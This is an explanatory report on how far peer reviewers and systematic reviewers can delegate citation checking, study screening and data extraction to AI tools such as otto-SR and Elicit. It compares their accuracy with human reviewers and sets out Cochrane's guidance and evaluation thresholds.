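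Reviewers wanted more control over citations for methods, theories and critiques. Their ratings of importance don't fully explain this. They rated comparisons almost as important as methods but weren't clearly less willing to delegate them than background citations. They rated critiques as less important than comparisons but were clearly less willing to delegate them than background citations, perhaps because judging whether an author has criticised someone's work fairly takes expertise.

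The amount of checking reviewers would hand over to AI varied far more from person to person than between types of citation. On the statistical model's scale, the standard deviation between reviewers was 3.2, and the largest effect of citation type was 0.75. The coding widened this gap somewhat by counting anyone who refused to use AI as level 1 for all seven types. Even so, a tool that set its autonomy by citation type would suit only some of its users.

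Reviewers also get little guidance. Fang and colleagues read the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six leading conferences, and only ICLR's encouraged reviewers to look up citations, without saying how many. One interviewee said that a paper might have a hundred citations, of which only "three to five papers" really matter. Others checked whichever citations interested them or left the checking to the authors. Most reviewers in the *GhostCite* survey likewise said they didn't check references carefully. A reviewer's choice of level 1 may therefore mean that nobody checks most of the citations.

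Respondents said checking is hard because of lack of time (87.7%), trouble finding the exact statement in the source (63.1%), unfamiliar subjects (43.3%) and not always having access to the cited paper (40.4%). When asked which tools they would like, 35.5% wanted help finding the supporting passage, the most common request, and 18.7% wanted a tool to verify that the claim reflects the source.

Finding the passage is level 2 on the scale and seems sensible to delegate, since people in the CSIRO experiment caught far more errors when given passages than when given a model's explanation. Help interpreting why a citation supports a claim, which 7.4% of reviewers asked for, may be riskier.

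These are stated preferences from a small, self-selected group. Of the authors the team emailed, 4.25% of those from CHI and 2.84% of those from AAAI, a large AI conference, completed the survey. People with strong views on citations or AI may have been more likely to answer. The survey also left out researchers in China because the team couldn't send them the gift cards it used as payment. This could have affected the results, since respondents elsewhere in Asia wanted much more AI autonomy than Europeans did.

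### How a systematic review works

A systematic review answers a question by collecting every study that meets criteria fixed in advance. The team writes a protocol, searches databases, screens the results, extracts data from the studies that qualify, assesses the quality of those studies and combines their results (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, 2026). In medicine this usually takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* (2026).

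Screening means deciding which records meet the criteria, first from titles and abstracts and then from the full papers. In a review of how often patients with chronic pain become addicted to opioids prescribed for use at home, a screener would exclude the 1980 letter because its patients were in hospital. Under the protocol, somebody has to check the setting, which most authors who cited the letter never mentioned.

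Data extraction means copying facts, such as the number of patients, the treatment and the outcome, from each study into a table. Each entry is a claim about one paper, so extraction accuracy roughly measures citation support.

Two measures describe how well someone screens studies. Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies the screener keeps, and specificity is the share of ineligible studies they reject. Missing an eligible study usually does more harm than keeping an ineligible one, because someone will read the ineligible study again and can still remove it.

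People make many mistakes when they screen studies and extract data. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research in which about 15% of extracted data items contained errors, most of them minor. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites a randomised trial in which one person screening abstracts missed about 13% of relevant studies. For this reason, careful teams have two people do each step independently.

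### otto-SR and its human rivals

In June 2025 a team led by Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, released a preprint about otto-SR, a system that uses language models to screen studies, extract data and assess risk of bias (the chance that a study's design distorted its result). A revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports direct comparisons between otto-SR and graduate-level researchers on screening and data extraction.

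| Task | Test material | otto-SR | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, sensitivity | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening, specificity | the same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extraction, accuracy | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The screening comparison treated the original reviews' decisions as correct, so otto-SR would be marked wrong for finding a study that the original reviewers had overlooked. For extraction, adjudicators decided the correct answers without knowing where each entry came from, which makes that comparison more convincing.

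The team also had otto-SR redo and update the main analyses of 12 reviews from Cochrane, an international network known for rigorous reviews in health care. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the additional studies may have been published after those reviews. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost one.

Two people reviewed every discrepancy and verified the data before the analysis that produced those changed results, so the work was not fully delegated. This is level 4 on Fang and colleagues' scale. The results are good evidence that software and people together can improve on published reviews, but they can't show what would have happened without the people.

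The comparison with humans also depends on which humans. The first version of the abstract, which Cao posted in June 2025, claimed that otto-SR outperformed the usual workflow with two reviewers. The revised version makes no such claim. Suppose two people each miss 13% of eligible studies, their mistakes are independent, and the team keeps any record that either of them selects. Both would miss

0.13 × 0.13 = 0.017

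or 1.7% of the studies, for a sensitivity of 98.3%. That is better than otto-SR's 96.7% and much better than the 81.7% of its human rivals.

Outsiders haven't been able to settle the matter. The UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* page, compiled for health librarians, says the system was still unreleased in 2026. The librarian who wrote the page had spoken to the developers but couldn't assess the tool without trying it.

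### Elicit and other tools

Elicit, which several researchers in the think-aloud study had used to summarise papers, now also screens studies and extracts data. Elicit reports that its abstract screening has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 93%, compared with 98% and 69% for pairs of human reviewers. The next table applies these rates to 10,000 records, of which 100 are eligible.

| Who screens | Eligible studies missed | Ineligible records kept |
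|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 3.3 | 208 |
| Researchers compared with otto-SR | 18.3 | 188 |
| Elicit, abstracts only | 3 | 693 |
| Two human reviewers, abstracts only | 2 | 3,069 |

The rows come from different tests, and Elicit's figures are the company's own, so the small differences mean little. The table does show the trade-off in adding a second reviewer. Two reviewers who keep anything doubtful miss almost nothing but have some 3,000 unnecessary papers to examine in full. By these figures, Elicit would miss about one more study than the pair but leave more than 2,000 fewer papers to examine.

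Results for data extraction are less favorable. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* (2025) compared the tool with people on 602 data points from 43 studies about skin conditions. Elicit was right 81.4% of the time and the human reviewers 86.7%. The difference, about 32 data points, wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show the two are equally good. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of such tools, concludes that Elicit's accuracy varies by field and that people should verify what it extracts.

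Extraction errors can also bias a review. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* describes a two-year programme in which experts supervised AI systems. The data the systems extracted had a median accuracy of 100% and a median completeness of 92%. Completeness was lower for studies with many subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings. If a tool tends to leave out non-significant results, a review based on its data will make treatments look better than they are, and an average accuracy score would not reveal the bias.

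The most realistic test took place during six reviews that were already under way. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (2025), Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues had versions of Claude extract data and a person verify it, while other people did the same work without AI. The two methods agreed on 77.2% of 9,341 data elements. Measured against the reference data, the AI-assisted method was 91.0% accurate, so about one element in eleven was wrong or missing even after a person had checked it.

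Whether these tools save time is disputed. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews* (2026) found seven evaluations published since January 2025 and reports that AI consistently improved efficiency. In Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* (2026), Cochrane's editor-in-chief reports that both the tools and their operators have needed long training there, and that so far the whole process has taken longer for each review than working by hand. Both accounts may be true, because evaluations usually time the task itself, while an organisation also spends time on training, set-up and checking. Some of that extra work should decrease as teams reuse a tool.

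### Who answers for the review

In November 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint position statement on AI (Flemyng and colleagues). The four organisations permit AI if authors can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review, and they require human oversight. Authors remain responsible for the decision to use AI, how they use it and its effect on the findings.

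Authors have to declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, what its data are or how certain the evidence is. They don't generally have to declare help with spelling or grammar. A declaration should give:

- the tool's name and version, and the date of use;
- the steps of the review it affected;
- evidence that the tool is sound and suits this particular review;
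- any financial or other interest the authors have in it;
- its limitations, and how these might affect the review.

The organisations also support a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). A version that Cochrane summarised in 2026 sorts uses of AI into five categories by task and type of tool.

| Category | What authors may do with the output |
|---|---|
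| Acceptable for use | Use it directly, allowing for known limitations |
| Human verification required | Use it after a person has checked it, typically by reading all of it |
| Requires validation within the review | Use it if a test within this review shows that it performs well enough |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Treat it as a starting point, or add it to the established method |
| Not acceptable for use | Nothing |

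Under the RAISE guidance, exploring the literature with an AI agent such as Elicit or Asta's paper search is "acceptable for use", but not as part of the formal search for evidence. Using AI to draft a protocol requires human verification. The main thing people ask of an AI research assistant is to summarise information across several studies, but RAISE doesn't recommend using AI for this, according to Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a tool vendor's summary of the guidance.

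The second category typically requires the checker to read the whole output, but this won't catch every error. For example, the checker can't tell whether the number of patients is wrong without opening the source.

Farhad Shokraneh, who studies review methods at Oxford and Bristol, told The New Republic that the guidance "tells people what to do, without telling them how to do it". One difficulty is that a team's own review may contain too few eligible studies to rule out a very poor screening tool. The 12 Cochrane reviews that otto-SR repeated originally had 64 eligible studies in total, or about five each. A tool that misses 45% of eligible studies would still find all five in a review 5% of the time, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Even with 30 eligible studies, a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%.

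Extraction is much easier to test this way than screening, because every study contains many data points. For screening, authors have to rely mainly on tests from other reviews, which are often hard to trust. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) found that evaluations report good performance but rarely provide safeguards that outsiders can verify.

### What counts as good enough

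Gartlehner acknowledges in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?* that there is no agreement on how accurate a tool must be. *Performance Metrics for AI in SLRs* found that the agencies that assess new treatments for health systems set no numerical thresholds.

Flemyng's *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (2025) surveyed 92 people with an interest in reviews and AI. They typically expected 95% accuracy for data extraction and 90% for judging risk of bias. Some respondents found the questions confusing, so these figures are a rough guide to what the field expects. Neither otto-SR nor the AI-assisted teams in the six live reviews reached 95% on extraction, and people working alone do worse still if about 15% of their entries contain errors.

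Cochrane is testing two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, on updates of its own reviews. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) uses a design from drug trials that compare several treatments with one control group and drop the treatments that perform badly. The control group in this study is the usual pair of human reviewers. The tools work both with people and fully automatically, so the study can compare levels of delegation on the same material.

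The slides for Gartlehner's talk *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* give the limits. The team will drop a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. One of the limits for data extraction is that a tool fails if more than 3% of its data contain a major error, meaning one that could lead to a wrong conclusion.

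A single person with a sensitivity of 87% would probably fail the screening test, as would the researchers compared with otto-SR. The limits are fair because the tool is being compared with two people. But a small team with only one screener might do better with a tool that Cochrane rejects. The team could also use the person and the tool together. If the person misses 13% of studies, the tool misses 3.3%, and their mistakes are independent, they would both miss the same 0.4%. Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second reviewer in rapid reviews for this reason, though a badly written abstract could mislead both.

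Cochrane expected results in late 2026. The study will also trace how errors affect a review's conclusions, which Gartlehner says nobody has yet measured. He has disclosed that one of his employers, the research institute RTI International, owns a stake in Nested Knowledge. The joint position asks authors to report this kind of interest.

### Expertise and responsibility

Learning is another reason to keep doing a task, besides accuracy. One of Fang and colleagues' interviewees checked references mainly to learn from them. People who stop checking may lose the skill they need to supervise the software. Reviewers already struggle with unfamiliar subjects, and one said that without a good knowledge of the field, "90% of the citations can't be verified". A new researcher who never screens abstracts or extracts data might not notice when a tool does it badly.

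There is little evidence for this concern, though it is reasonable. Only three of the 203 survey respondents raised deskilling, but the question was about tools and didn't ask about it. The survey didn't measure skill, and Cochrane's study doesn't measure what reviewers learn. Any loss of skill also depends on what people were checking before. If a reviewer reads only five of 100 cited papers, having software check the other 95 takes away no practice, but having it check those five would.

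One interviewee said that after delegating everything to AI, "I don't think I can take responsibility as a reviewer anymore". Yet senior researchers routinely take responsibility for work they haven't checked line by line. The lead author of a systematic review, for example, may never see most of the records that colleagues screened. This is acceptable because the author chose competent people, gave them a protocol and can show how they reached their decisions. The joint position sets much the same conditions for using software.

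Peer review has no comparable record, so a conference usually can't tell which citations a reviewer opened, which ones a tool checked, or how often that tool is wrong. Conferences also invite reviewers for their own judgement, and a reviewer who passes on a tool's verdict isn't providing that. The interviewee's worry therefore applies more to peer review than to systematic reviews, at least until reviewers have to report which checks they delegated.

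### Dividing the work by stakes or by error rate

Some of Fang and colleagues' interviewees would check the crucial citations themselves and leave the rest to AI. Systematic reviewers increasingly use AI's measured performance to decide what to hand over. In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) tested three language models on data from clinical trials, and they argue for setting the amount of automation separately for each task, according to how well the models do it.

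Each approach leaves out something the other includes. Suppose a citation has a probability *b* of being bad, AI misses a share *m* of bad citations, and a person misses a share *h*. Let *c* be the cost of a missed error and *t* the cost of a person's time, both in minutes. Replacing the AI's check with a person's is worth the time if

*b*(*m* − *h*)*c* > *t*

With *b* = 0.1, *m* = 0.3, *h* = 0.15 and *t* = 5, the person should do the check if a missed error would lose them more than about 333 minutes (five and a half hours). With these values, higher stakes favour the human check, as the interviewees assumed. But if AI misses only 5% of bad citations, *m* − *h* is negative, and higher stakes strengthen the case for using the AI.

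The next example applies this to a manuscript with 20 methodology citations and 60 background citations. A tenth of the citations are bad. The reviewer has time to check 20 and misses 15% of the bad ones among them. AI checks the rest. The table gives the average number of bad citations missed, with those about methodology in brackets. All the rates are invented, and the example ignores false alarms.

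| What the reviewer checks | AI misses 5% for methodology, 30% for background | AI misses 30% for methodology, 5% for background |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 methodology citations | 2.1 (0.3) | 0.6 (0.3) |
| 20 of the background citations | 1.6 (0.1) | 1.1 (0.6) |

Dividing citation checks by stakes works well if AI is worse at checking methodology citations than background citations, but it is the poorer choice if the reverse is true. Reviewers can't yet tell which is the case, because published tests of citation checkers don't seem to report error rates for these types of citation. Until those rates are available, a reasonable default is for reviewers to check the most important citations themselves, which also preserves the practice and responsibility they value.

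The stakes of an error are also hard to judge. The claim that addiction is rare in patients who take opioids would often appear in a paper's introduction, with the 1980 letter cited as background. The paper's own results might not depend on the claim, so a reviewer who divided the work by importance would leave it to software or skip it. Neither that approach nor a test that counts every error equally would have reflected the risk to patients whose doctors later relied on the claim. Cochrane's separate limit for major errors does require someone to consider what a mistake could lead to, but only for the conclusions of the review in question.
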